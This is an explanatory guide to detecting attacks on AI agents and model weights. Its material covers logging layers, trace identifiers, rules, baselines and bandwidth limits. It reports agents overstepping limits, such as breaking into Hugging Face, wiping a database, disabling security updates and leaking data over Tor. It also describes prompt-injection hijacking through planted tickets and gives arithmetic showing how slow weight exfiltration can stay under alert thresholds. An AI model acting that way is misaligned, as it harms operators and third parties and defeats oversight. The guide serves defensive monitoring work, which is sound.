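# Threat detection for AI systems: alerts, behavioural analytics and predictive threat modelling

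## What threat detection for an AI system has to find

Threat detection for an AI system means using records of what models, agents, accounts and servers do to notice when someone or something is attacking the system, abusing it or going beyond its limits. These records, which security engineers call telemetry, include logs, network flow counts and the step-by-step histories of automated tasks. Access controls and filters stop some attacks, and detection is for those that get past them. Detection produces alerts, which somebody then has to triage by making a first decision to dismiss, investigate or escalate each one.

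Most of the methods come from ordinary computer security, where engineers have used them since the 1980s. AI systems add new things to steal and a new way in, since a model may follow instructions in text it reads. The software itself can also be the attacker, which older security teams had little reason to consider. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* recounts.

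In this example, an invented company runs a customer-support agent. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. This one can read support tickets, search the company's documents and query a customer database. It handles 1,000,000 sessions a day, and in about 10 of them, text planted by an attacker takes control of it. Both figures are assumptions. The company doesn't know how many sessions were taken over or which ones.

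### What there is to watch

A session enters through the API gateway, the server that checks the caller's key and counts requests. The account and key records behind it contain the caller's identity, the address the calls come from and the number that arrive in an hour. The gateway forwards the caller's message to an inference server, which holds the model in memory and computes its replies.

That machine holds the model weights, the learned parameters that make the model what it is, so anyone who copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the security firm Irregular, summarises a report that the firm's chief executive wrote with the research institute RAND. The report lists 38 distinct ways to attack weights and considers attackers from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. The useful telemetry here is file reads on the machines that store weights and the volume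 of traffic leaving those machines. If the support company rents its model from a developer, only the developer has those records.

The orchestrating software around the model, called the harness, assembles the prompt, receives the model's request to use a tool, runs the tool and feeds the result back. A tool call is one such request, with its arguments and result. A trace is the ordered record of every step in a session. For example, a trace for the support agent might show it reading a ticket, searching documents, querying one customer's record and replying.

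A trace contains only what the harness logs, so it can miss some of what an agent does. According to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* (2026), the security vendor Sysdig counted roughly seven processes per logged action when it monitored agents from the kernel, the core of the operating system. Sysdig sells kernel monitoring and drew the figure from early use of its own product, so the exact number deserves little weight. It is still believable that agents start more processes than their logs show, because a single shell command often starts several programs.

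The agent's tools and credentials need to be monitored separately from the agent itself. The support agent holds a password or token for the customer database, and a thief who takes it can get into the database without the agent. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a taxonomy of threats to agents, also describes a "rug pull", in which a tool is harmless when a company installs it and turns malicious once the company trusts it. Checking a tool only at installation is therefore not enough.

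Model developers also have to guard the research clusters where they train and test. The secrets there are harder to contain than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to attack these secrets and points out that know-how is spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads. Someone can give some of it away in a brief conversation, which leaves no telemetry.

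### Four sources of harm

Someone building a monitor needs to sort threats to agents by who is acting, because that largely determines where the first sign appears. Official lists tend to sort them by what has gone wrong with the model instead. For example, a US government request for comments in the Federal Register (2026) separates models that encounter hostile data, models with a deliberately placed backdoor, and uncompromised models that do harm anyway.

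The first sign of an outside intruder is usually in the records of accounts and keys, such as a run of failed logins or the support agent's database token being used on a machine where the agent does not run. If the intruder bypasses the login by exploiting a flaw in a server, the first sign is in that server's processes and outgoing traffic.

Attackers now use agents for this work too. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports an alert from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which judges that these tools increase the speed of attacks and the number of victims but don't change the techniques or the vulnerabilities targeted. Existing rules for known techniques should therefore remain useful, but analysts who read alerts the next morning may respond too late. In one ransomware campaign that Sysdig studied, an agent diagnosed and repaired its own failed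 login in 31 seconds, according to Help Net Security.

A customer who misuses the model has a valid key and logs in normally, so the account records look clean at first. The misuse shows up at the API gateway, in the requests the account sends over time. *Dangerous Activity Detection for AI Agent Trajectories*, from the data company Snowflake, describes a user who wants to compromise a third party's system and spreads the work over requests that each look harmless. At the support company, this might be a caller who opens hundreds of sessions and gets the model to reveal one stranger's address in each. A monitor that scores each session separately would probably miss this, but one that combines a week of the account's sessions might catch it.

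The US standards institute NIST defines agent hijacking as an attacker inserting malicious instructions into data that an agent may take in, causing it to take unintended, harmful actions. Suppose an attacker files a ticket containing instructions addressed to a support agent. A day later, the agent reads the ticket while helping another customer and looks up a customer record unrelated to that customer's question. The gateway has recorded a harmless request from an innocent customer, and the database has recorded a valid credential. The first sign of the attack is in the agent's trace, which shows a tool call prompted by the ticket rather than by the customer's question.

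Scanning incoming text for instructions would catch some of this. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes a variant that such scanning would miss, in which the attacker plants false data with no instruction in it, such as a wrong value for a financial parameter. The agent then performs its task correctly on bad input. Even the trace may look ordinary, and the first sign may be a wrong result downstream.

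The last source is an agent that exceeds its task with no attacker present. The risks NIST identifies include models that harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". In guidance quoted in ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments*, five allied governments give the example of an agent that is told to maximise uptime and switches off security updates to avoid reboots. The same article mentions an agent that wiped the production database of a startup, PocketOS, in nine seconds. At the support company, the agent might try to answer a customer's question more fully by sending restricted financial data that the customer has no right to see.

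The trace is again the first place to look, especially the steps just after the agent is denied access. In The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, Chetan Arora of Monash University says a monitor should raise a red flag when an agent is denied and then tries another way. This sign is worth watching but produces false alarms, since a competent agent also tries another way when a file has moved. Where the trace is missing or incomplete, network traffic may give the first warning. The UK's AI Security Institute caught one of its test agents because unusual data was leaving through the anonymity network Tor, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that its team contained the incident within an hour.

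It is uncertain how much of the harm comes from this last source. Craig Porter, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, predicted that internal policy violations would cause at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions and malicious attacks would cause the rest, according to TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*. His figure counts misbehaving agents together with employees who paste in too much. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the firm Manifold Security has recorded 59 public incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents did harm that their operator did not intend. Companies chose to disclose those incidents, or had to, so 59 is a minimum. Neither number is the rate per session that the support company would want.

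*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines an "agentic insider threat" as an agent whose training left it with the wrong goals, but which behaves correctly in tests and misbehaves only afterwards. By that definition, no test before deployment can find one. Some researchers argue that monitoring in use is therefore the only defence, but agents can also misbehave during tests, as those that broke into Hugging Face did. Monitoring can miss a threat too, since the survey acknowledges that logging cannot detect a dormant fault until it is triggered.

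These sources can be hard to tell apart. An intruder with a stolen key looks like a customer, and one with the agent's token looks like the agent. A backdoored model doesn't fit any of the categories well, because the attacker acted months earlier, perhaps on a research cluster, and is gone by the time the harm appears. The categories are still useful when an alert comes in, because the source determines whether the remedy is to revoke a key, close an account, quarantine a ticket, or take a tool away from the agent.

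### Rules and baselines

In 1987 Dorothy Denning published "An Intrusion-Detection Model", which much later work builds on. She hypothesised that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves using it abnormally, so a program could find break-ins in the system's audit records without knowing which weakness the intruder used. Each record in her model holds a subject (who acted), an action, an object (what it was done to), any error, the resources used and the time. The program uses these records to build a profile of each subject's normal activity and flags departures from it.

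One simple profile is a mean and a standard deviation. If the support agent makes *m* database queries in an average session, with standard deviation *s*, the program flags any session outside *m* ± *d·s*, where *d* is a chosen threshold. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at most 1/*d*² of sessions fall outside this range, whatever the shape of the distribution. With *d* = 4 that is 6.25%, or up to 62,500 of the company's million sessions. Real distributions usually produce far fewer flags, but the guarantee alone still allows a long queue for the analysts.

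This is anomaly-based detection. The learned description of normal behaviour is the baseline, and an anomaly is activity that departs from it by more than a set amount, whether or not it does any harm. In rule-based detection, an engineer writes down in advance what an attack looks like, and everything else passes as normal. For example, the rule "Alert if the agent's database token connects from any machine but the agent's own" catches a stolen token whenever the telemetry records such a connection, but it catches nothing else. A baseline can catch an attack that nobody foresaw, but it also flags harmless new behaviour and misses any attack that stays within normal behaviour.

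Commercial tools that build baselines of people's behaviour are called user behaviour analytics. In 2015, Gartner extended the term to user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), which also covers devices, servers and applications. An AI agent is an entity in this sense, but it is hard to baseline because it can acquire a new tool partway through a job, and the old baseline then no longer describes it.

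Writing rules requires a list of known attacks, and for AI systems the usual one is MITRE ATLAS. MITRE is an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government. Its fact sheet, MITRE (2023), describes ATLAS as a living knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques, drawn from real attacks and from realistic demonstrations by security teams. ATLAS complements MITRE ATT&CK, the older catalogue for conventional intrusions, and follows its model. A tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The hijacked support agent that sends out a customer's record would come under the technique "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation".

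ATLAS has grown quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques for the September 2025 release. That release also began to grade each technique as feasible (shown in research), demonstrated (shown on a realistic system) or realized (used by a real attacker). Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit one project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and announce monthly releases. By August the training body EC-Council counted 170 techniques, probably including sub-techniques. But a catalogue of attacks does not by itself provide alerts. The October release of ATT&CK contains 703 detection strategies for company systems, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), whereas the September 2025 count for ATLAS included mitigations and case studies but no detection strategies.

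### Measuring a detector

Suppose the support company tests a detector on 1,000 recorded sessions, having planted hijacking text in 100 of them.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked sessions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless sessions | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

A detector that checks 100 real attacks and 900 harmless events might raise alerts on 90 of the attacks and 18 of the harmless events. Its recall, the share of real attacks that raise an alert, is then 90%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless events that raise an alert, is 2%. Its precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, is 90 of 108, or about 83%.

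A false-positive rate of 2% means that 2% of harmless sessions trigger an alert, not that 2% of alerts are false. In this test, about 17% of alerts are false. Precision also depends on how common attacks are, so it would be far lower in the company's live traffic, where one session in 100,000 is a hijacking, than in the test, where one in ten is.

### Alerts, behaviour and prediction

Threat detection has three levels. Analysts use reactive alerts to find current activity that matches a known attack. They use behavioural analytics, which compares activity with a learned baseline, to find accounts or agents acting unlike themselves or their peers. They use predictive threat modelling to estimate which attacks on the system are likely, with probabilities they can later check against what happened.

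Each level depends on the ones before it. A baseline requires telemetry good enough to describe normal sessions, with known attacks removed. If the ten hijacked sessions a day go into the training data unmarked, the program learns to treat them as normal. Prediction requires a history of attempts by route and date, and most of that history consists of alerts that analysts have confirmed. A company that has never confirmed a hijacking has very little data to forecast from, and it cannot easily tell whether there were none or it missed them.

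A later level does not make an earlier one redundant. A thief who uses a stolen database token at the agent's usual pace may produce no anomaly, but a one-line rule catches the token being used from the wrong machine. A forecast that tickets are the most likely route for next month's hijackings can help the company decide where to look, but it does not identify a particular session. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* makes a similar case about tools. It warns that a separate system for agents ends up as "a second console nobody watches". It recommends keeping the existing stack as the foundation, including SIEM (security information and event management, the software that collects telemetry centrally and runs rules over it) and UEBA, and feeding the agents' tool calls and identities into it.

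SC Media concedes that the older tools have a real gap. Standard SIEM rules fire on volume, speed or known patterns, and an agent can exceed its authority without triggering any of them. To catch this, someone must first write down what the agent is allowed to do. The support agent, for example, might be allowed to access only one record per session, that of the customer who is asking. Arora, in The Indian Express, expects many organisations to skip this step and check their agents against "a vague, unwritten sense of 'good behaviour'".

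## Recording what models and agents do

An analyst can check an agent's behaviour against a rule or a baseline only if the company recorded it. Most companies already collect some telemetry for billing and fixing faults, but it often lacks the fields that investigators need. For example, the support company can bill for a session by counting tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) without recording which customer record the agent opened.

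### What each layer adds

The useful telemetry comes from seven layers, and each of them exposes attacks that the others can miss.

| Layer | Fields an investigator needs | An attack that is invisible without them |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud control plane and identity | Who acted, credential, address, resource, whether the cloud allowed it | An intruder creates a second key for an account that can read the model weights |
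| Network flows | Source, destination, port, times, bytes in each direction | A server sends the weights out slowly over several weeks |
| Host processes | Program, full command, parent process, user, files opened | A script that the agent runs starts a second program, which reads a password file |
| Gateway requests | Account, key identifier, caller's address, time, size, response status | A thief uses a customer's key from a new network |
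| Model calls | Model requested, model that answered, server address, messages sent, token counts | Someone changes a setting so that every prompt passes through an attacker's server |
| Tool calls and results | Tool, arguments, result, identity used, permission decision | A hijacked agent opens the record of an unrelated customer |
| Agent memory | Old and new text, the session that wrote it, where the text came from | An instruction planted in one session changes what the agent does a week later |

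The control plane is the interface through which engineers and programs create machines, change permissions and issue keys. Cloud providers usually log these changes by default, but they may not log reads of individual files. On Amazon's cloud, for example, customers have to switch on logging of file reads. The default log would therefore record the creation of a key but not its use to copy model weights.

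Network flow records contain no message text, so encryption does not affect them. Someone who copies a 1 TB weights file over 30 days sends about 33 GB a day, which may not stand out on a busy server. To detect this, an analyst has to add up the bytes sent to each destination over weeks.

Records of model calls should include the server address and the name of the model that answered, as well as the provider's name, to help identify the system in use. According to *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises telemetry, the recorded provider name may differ from the actual provider. Many services accept requests in OpenAI's format and pass them on to other companies' models.

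Agent memory is text that the harness saves in one session and gives to the model in later ones. If the company does not record where a memory came from, an analyst who finds the agent following an instruction that nobody in the session gave may be unable to trace it.

*BekchiAI* (Toruk, 2026) describes a monitoring platform whose core events are the session start, model calls, tool calls, tool results, web addresses opened, plans, denials and the outcome. Denials are important to log because a record of only successful calls can't show that an agent was refused and then tried another way. The core list has no event for a change to memory, so the support company would have to add one.

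A company that can't collect everything at once can use the minimum telemetry requirements from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which are meant to help engineers pick log sources for known attack techniques. The support company may rent its model and hold no weights, so tool calls and database identities are probably the best things to log first.

### Joining the records

These records are much more useful when an analyst can tell which of them belong to the same session. The usual method is a trace identifier, a random number that the first component creates and every later component copies into its own records. In the format set by the web standards body W3C, 32 hexadecimal digits identify the trace and another 16 identify the operation that made the request. OpenTelemetry calls a single timed operation a span. Each span stores its parent's identifier, so an analyst can work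 out which operation started which.

At the support company, the gateway creates the identifier when a customer's message arrives and passes it to the harness in a request header. The harness attaches it to each model call and tool call, and the database records it with the query. The gateway should not accept an identifier from the caller, because an attacker could reuse one from another session and mix up the records.

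Here is part of an invented trace in which all six records carry the same identifier.

| Time (UTC) | Layer | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02.1 | Gateway | Customer 5521 asks about a late refund |
| 09:14:02.6 | Model call | Model requests a search for similar tickets |
| 09:14:02.9 | Tool call | Search returns ticket 88417, written by customer 7046 |
| 09:14:04.2 | Model call | Model requests customer record 9003 |
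| 09:14:04.3 | Tool call | Harness allows the lookup of record 9003 |
| 09:14:04.4 | Database | Session credential reads record 9003 |

The agent looks up customer records all day, so the lookup of record 9003 would not attract attention by itself. With the whole trace, the analyst can see that customer 5521 never mentioned record 9003 and that the number first appears in the text of ticket 88417. The company can then quarantine the ticket and find every other session that read it. The ticket arrived a day earlier under a different trace identifier, so the analyst has to search for the ticket number, and then for the account that wrote the ticket, to find the attacker.

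Some records lack the identifier. Apollo GraphQL's *OpenTelemetry Integration* documents a server that connects agents to company data. The server gives all spans in a request the same identifier and passes that identifier to downstream systems, but metrics and log lines written outside a span do not include it. The server also exports no traces until someone configures it to.

Programs that an agent starts from a shell also do not receive the identifier in a header, because they receive no web request. The harness can instead pass the identifier in an environment variable, a setting that a program inherits from the one that started it. Network flows and cloud control-plane logs usually lack the identifier, so an analyst has to match them to a session by time, address and credential. This works well only if each credential belongs to one session.

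### Why agents need their own identities

Suppose the support agent, a billing program and three engineers all use the same database password. After the hijacking, the database log shows that "support-app" read record 9003, but the analyst can't tell which of the five it was. The company can stop the attack by revoking the password, but this also cuts off the billing program and the engineers.

To attribute an action, the company needs to know which agent acted, in which session and for which customer. It could issue each session its own credential, which expires after a few minutes and works only for that customer's record. A million sessions a day would require about 12 new credentials a second on average. In the example, the database would then deny access to record 9003, and the company could alert on the denial.

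If one agent hands work to another, the second needs a separate credential that also identifies the first. Otherwise the analyst can trace an action only to the second agent. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* advises companies to define the permissions between agents explicitly and to keep audit trails of prompts, tools and outputs. It recommends Microsoft's own identity product, but the advice applies equally to other products.

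A credential is stronger evidence of which agent acted than the agent's name in a log. The OpenTelemetry conventions include a field for the agent's identifier, but the agent's own software fills it in, so an intruder who controls that software can write anything there. A database checks a credential before accepting it, but the credential may have been stolen, so a company should also log which machine used it.

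### The OpenTelemetry conventions for AI

A company whose agents are built on different frameworks needs them all to use the same field names. OpenTelemetry is the main attempt to standardise these names. CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026) describes the overall project as ready for widespread production use, but its conventions for generative AI still have the status "Development", which means that names and definitions can change.

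The conventions have changed often. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor's account, version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, version 1.38 added details of tool calls, and version 1.39 added conventions for MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools. In June 2026, version 1.42 deprecated the AI definitions in the main collection and moved them to a separate one, according to Rubinlake's *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability*. The software vendor TrueFoundry reports that the new collection still had no official release on 21 August.

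These changes can break detection without anyone noticing. A rule that looks for `gen_ai.system` stops matching once the agent's software switches to the new field, and analysts see only fewer alerts. OpenTelemetry says existing software should keep sending the old version unless the operator opts in to the new one, so two agents at the same company may use different names for the same thing. The company can translate both into its own fixed names as records arrive. After every upgrade, it should also test each rule with an event that should trigger it.

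The defaults are a bigger problem for investigators, because recording the system instructions and the messages sent to the model is opt-in. Under the conventions, a record must include the name of the operation and the provider, and should include the agent's identifier and version and the conversation identifier where these are available. With the default settings, the support company would have the token counts for the hijacked session but not the text of ticket 88417 as the model received it.

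Adding the conventions to a new framework also takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). The project is testing whether a team of agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code. An automatic checker compares the resulting telemetry with the conventions, but it probably can't detect a tool call that the code never recorded, so reviewers should look for missing calls. In 2026, OpenTelemetry was still asking for help to stabilise how trace identifiers are passed through environment variables.

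### How much to store

Suppose each of the support company's 1,000,000 daily sessions has 40 steps, which makes 40 million records a day.

| Size of a record | Per day | Over 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 KB | 80 GB | 14.4 TB |
| 20 KB | 800 GB | 144 TB |

A 2 KB record has room for times, identifiers, the tool's name and its arguments, while a 20 KB record can also hold several pages of text. In measurements by Toruk, four models working through 2,057 short test tasks used on average between about 750 and 1,310 tokens per model call, or 3 to 5 KB at roughly four bytes of English text per token. So 2 KB is too little for the full text even on short tasks, and a support agent that reads long documents would need more.

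The total also depends on how the harness logs the conversation. Harnesses usually send the model the whole conversation at every call. If each of the 40 steps adds 2 KB and the harness logs the full input each time, the records grow from 2 KB to 80 KB, and the session takes up 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 1,640 KB instead of 80 KB. At a million sessions a day, that is 1.64 TB a day. The harness can avoid this by storing each message once and referring to it by an identifier.

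Searching the data may cost far more than storing it. At an assumed $0.02 per gigabyte a month, storing 144 TB costs about $2,900 a month. Many SIEM vendors charge by the volume of data they take in. At an assumed $2 per gigabyte, 800 GB a day costs $48,000 a month, not counting the cost of computing behavioural features at each step. The company could send only the 2 KB records to the SIEM, for $4,800 a month, and keep the full text in cheap storage under the same trace identifier.

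The company could also store less. A random 1% of sessions is enough to study normal behaviour but would miss nearly all the attacks. If ten sessions are hijacked in a day, the chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. A better approach would be to keep the sessions in which something unusual happened, such as a denial or a lookup of a second customer's record, but this only works for attacks whose signs the company already knows.

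A reasonable compromise is to keep everything in full for 14 days and then delete the long text from sessions that raised no alert. This takes 11.2 TB for the first 14 days and 13.3 TB for the remaining 166, or about 24.5 TB in total, plus storage for the sessions with alerts. However, an analyst who hears of an attack in the third week may find the text gone. Tool arguments, permission decisions, identities and memory changes are worth keeping for all 180 days because they are short and hard to reconstruct.

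For long documents, the company can keep a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text. The same text always produces the same hash, so an analyst who finds one malicious ticket can find every session in which a model read an identical copy. An attacker can prevent these matches by changing one character in each copy. The hash also can't be turned back into the ticket, so the company has to store the original somewhere else.

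### Privacy and zero-retention contracts

A full trace contains the customer's question and whatever the agent looked up to answer it. After a few months, the log is a second copy of much of the customer database, and more employees may be able to search it than can search the database. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. Security is a legitimate reason to keep logs, but it doesn't justify keeping every conversation indefinitely.

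Hashing gives personal details limited protection, because someone who obtains the log can hash every possible phone number and look for matches. A keyed hash prevents this because it also depends on a secret stored elsewhere, but the data remains personal as long as the company can link it to a customer. The company should remove passwords and tokens before it writes the log. It can also encrypt the text separately, require analysts to open a case before they read it, and record who reads what.

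Some model developers offer contracts under which they keep no prompts or outputs after answering. If the support company rents its model on these terms, the developer can't help it reconstruct a hijacked session, and the company's own log may be the only record of what happened.

Such contracts also limit what the developer can detect. The developer can run a detector on a request while the text is in memory, and may be able to keep the score, the account and the time, but it can't recheck old requests when it has a better detector. Misuse spread over hundreds of harmless-looking sessions is particularly hard to catch, because the developer has to decide in advance which details of each session to save. A customer with sensitive data may reasonably accept these limits, but both sides should know what the contract lets the developer keep.

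### Keeping logs where the agent cannot alter them

An agent with shell access may be able to delete the logs on its own machine, whether on an attacker's instructions or to free disk space, and to stop the program that sends the logs elsewhere. The platform that Toruk describes has a related weakness, because an operator can stop an agent remotely only if the agent's software can reach the control channel to collect the command. Telemetry sent from inside the agent's own program similarly depends on that program working.

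The company should therefore also collect records from outside the agent's reach. The harness can run on a different machine from the tools, and the gateway, database and network equipment can keep their own logs. All of them should send records immediately to a separate cloud account with different administrators, using a credential that can add records but not change or delete them. Write-once storage, which blocks deletions until a set date, also protects the logs from an intruder who steals an administrator's password.

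A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. For each record *rᵢ*, the logging system computes *hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)*, where *H* is the hash function and *hᵢ₋₁* is the hash stored with the previous record. If someone edits record 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute those hashes, so the system should copy the latest hash to another location every minute or so. The chain cannot detect a record that was false when it was written.

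Missing records need their own alert. If the harness numbers the steps in each session, a jump from step 11 to step 13 means that the record of step 12 is missing. The company can also compare logs from different layers. If the database logged 12 reads under a session's credential and the trace contains only 11 database calls, either the harness failed to log one or something else used the credential.

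### What the law and official guidance ask for

The EU AI Act requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 places a similar duty on the organisations that use the systems.

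These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An ordinary customer-support agent probably falls outside both groups. Even for high-risk systems, the articles set general purposes for the logs, such as identifying risks, and do not mention tool arguments or trace identifiers, so a company could comply and still be unable to investigate a hijacking.

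In the United States, NIST is writing voluntary guidance. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) adapts NIST's general security framework to AI. That framework already includes generating log records and making them available for continuous monitoring. The profile is still a preliminary draft, dated December 2025. The project's web page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, now uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI" and lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST is also preparing AI versions of the controls in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security measures. Under the existing catalogue, an audit record should contain the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome and the identities involved.

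The most practical official advice is older and covers computer systems in general. *Best practices for event logging and threat detection* (2024), from the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in several countries, recommends central collection, protected storage and consistent timestamps. The useful fields it lists include a session identifier, the user's identity and the command executed, which all have direct equivalents in an agent's trace. It also warns that default retention periods are often too short, because an organisation can take up to 18 months to discover an incident. For the support company, 18 months of logs would take three times the space of 180 days, or about 43 TB at 2 KB a step and 432 TB at 20 KB.

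## Rules and alerts for known attacks

The support company can write rules that search these records for known attacks. When a rule raises an alert, the analyst can see which condition the activity met. The hard part is finding a condition that attackers meet but ordinary customers rarely do.

### From a technique to a working rule

The engineer starts with a technique from ATLAS or ATT&CK, preferably one that ATLAS grades as realized. She then works out what trace the technique leaves, picks the log that records it, writes the condition and tests it on past data. Finally, she gives the rule an owner and a response.

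A person writing a detection rule for an attack on an AI system has to work out largely on their own what traces the attack leaves. Sundar (2026) reports in *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* that MITRE planned to produce data sources and detection methods for these attacks during 2026.

Both catalogues list the use of valid accounts as a technique, which includes the use of stolen API keys. A thief with a working key gets in on the first attempt, so there is no failed login to find. But the thief usually calls from a different network than the customer, and the gateway log records the key and the caller's address.

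Suppose 2,000 business customers use API keys, and the company keeps a list of the networks each key should call from and the models it may use.

```
for each request at the gateway:
    if request.network is not on the key's network list
       or request.model is not on the key's model list:
        alert "possible stolen key" (at most once a day per key)
```

The engineer runs this over the last 30 days of gateway logs. Suppose it raises 450 alerts, or 15 a day, and 390 of them come from 13 customers whose cloud provider keeps changing their addresses. Once she corrects those customers' address lists, 60 alerts remain, or two a day, which an analyst has time to check.

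She learns about false alarms from the replay but very little about recall, because nobody knows whether those 30 days include a theft. She therefore sends requests with five test keys from an unlisted network and checks that all five raise an alert. Hijacking is harder to imitate, but Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE's project has written code that attacks a company chatbot with planted instructions, and plans to release it publicly.

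The owner here might be the engineer on call for accounts. The response could be to block the new network, phone the customer and then replace the key. Revoking the key immediately would stop the thief sooner but also cut off the customer's own service.

If the lists are accurate, the company can reject these requests. The AI developer Anthropic rejects operations on sensitive resources from outside approved networks, even when the credentials are valid, according to its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 (2026). A rejected request should still raise an alert, because it may mean someone has the key. Neither the rule nor the block helps if the thief works from inside the customer's own network, for example on a compromised laptop, and requests only the usual models.

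### An agent contacting an unapproved destination

The second rule checks where an agent connects. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a model reached the internet during a security test and broke into another organisation's systems. An alert on the first unexpected connection might have exposed them sooner.

```
for each name lookup or outgoing connection from an agent's machine:
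    if the destination is not on the list for this agent's task:
        alert "unapproved destination"
        attach trace identifier, program, bytes sent, blocked or allowed
```

A name lookup, the request that turns a website's name into a network address, can reveal an attempt to connect even when the firewall blocks the connection. The records should come from the firewall or a proxy (a separate server that relays the agent's web traffic) so that the agent can't alter them.

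The support agent only needs to connect to a few services, such as its model provider, the document store and the customer database, so its list of allowed destinations is short and almost any alert is worth investigating. A coding agent that downloads software packages needs a much longer list, and engineers will keep adding to it.

An approved destination can also receive stolen data. If an agent may use a code-hosting site, it can upload files to a stranger's account there without contacting an unapproved site. To catch this, the proxy has to check which account the agent is using as well as which site.

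### An unusual read of model weights

The support company rents its model, so the third rule is for a company that stores model weights itself. One part of the rule covers reads of the weights file, and the other covers data leaving the network.

One rule checks each read of a weights file. It raises the alert "unapproved read of weights" if the program is not on the approved list or if an employee started the read without a second person's approval.

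every hour, for all traffic leaving the weights network:
    for days in 1, 2, 7, 30, 90:
        if bytes sent in the last [days] > limit[days]:
            alert "unusual outgoing volume"
```

The second part needs several time windows because a thief who sends data slowly enough can stay below any daily limit. For example, sending one terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits) at 10 Mbit/s takes 800,000 seconds, which is about 108 GB a day for about 9.3 days.

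Suppose the network normally sends out 200 GB a day, with a standard deviation of 50 GB, and the company sets each limit three standard deviations above the average. The daily limit is then 350 GB. On an average day the thief brings the total to 308 GB, which raises no alert.

The thief's total traffic over *n* days grows in proportion to *n*. If the days are independent, the standard deviation of total normal traffic grows only in proportion to √*n*, so the theft is easier to detect over a longer window.

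| Window | Normal total | Limit | Total with the thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 200 GB | 350 GB | 308 GB |
| 2 days | 400 GB | 612 GB | 616 GB |
| 7 days | 1,400 GB | 1,797 GB | 2,156 GB |

The two-day total barely exceeds its limit, but the seven-day total would exceed its limit on about the fourth day, when less than half the file is gone.

A slower thief can still avoid detection. Someone who takes *x* GB a day crosses the limit when *nx* > 3*σ*√*n*, where *σ* is the daily standard deviation and *n* is the number of days. This happens after (3*σ*/*x*)² days. At 20 GB a day, the thief would cross the limit after 56 days but needs only 50 to take the whole terabyte. A thief can take a file of *S* GB unnoticed by staying below 9*σ*²/*S* GB a day. For the terabyte, that limit is 22.5 GB a day, so the theft takes at least 44 days.

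If the company moves the weights to a quieter network where *σ* is 10 GB, the thief's safe rate falls to 0.9 GB a day and the theft takes about three years. Separating the weights from other traffic therefore helps far more than adjusting the limits. Real traffic grows over time and jumps when a product launches, so the long windows will raise more false alarms than the formula predicts.

The company should add up traffic to all destinations, because a thief can split the file among many. It should also base the alert threshold on the size of the smallest useful copy of the model. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1 TB at 8 bits per parameter but only 500 GB at 4 bits.

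### Limits on outbound bandwidth

An alert is no help if the theft ends before anyone reads it. At 10 Gbit/s, an attacker can steal one terabyte in about 13 minutes. A bandwidth limit slows the theft enough for someone to respond.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025, as part of a stricter security standard called AI Safety Level 3. These controls restrict how fast data can leave the environments that hold model weights, and security systems can block traffic when the volume looks unusual. The limits were not yet low enough to make it very difficult for an attacker to take the weights before being detected, but Anthropic expected them to become so over time.

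Anthropic's fuller report on the standard calls the control experimental. It also says that to access weights, an employee has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get temporary permission from a second person. The read rule can check reads against these approvals.

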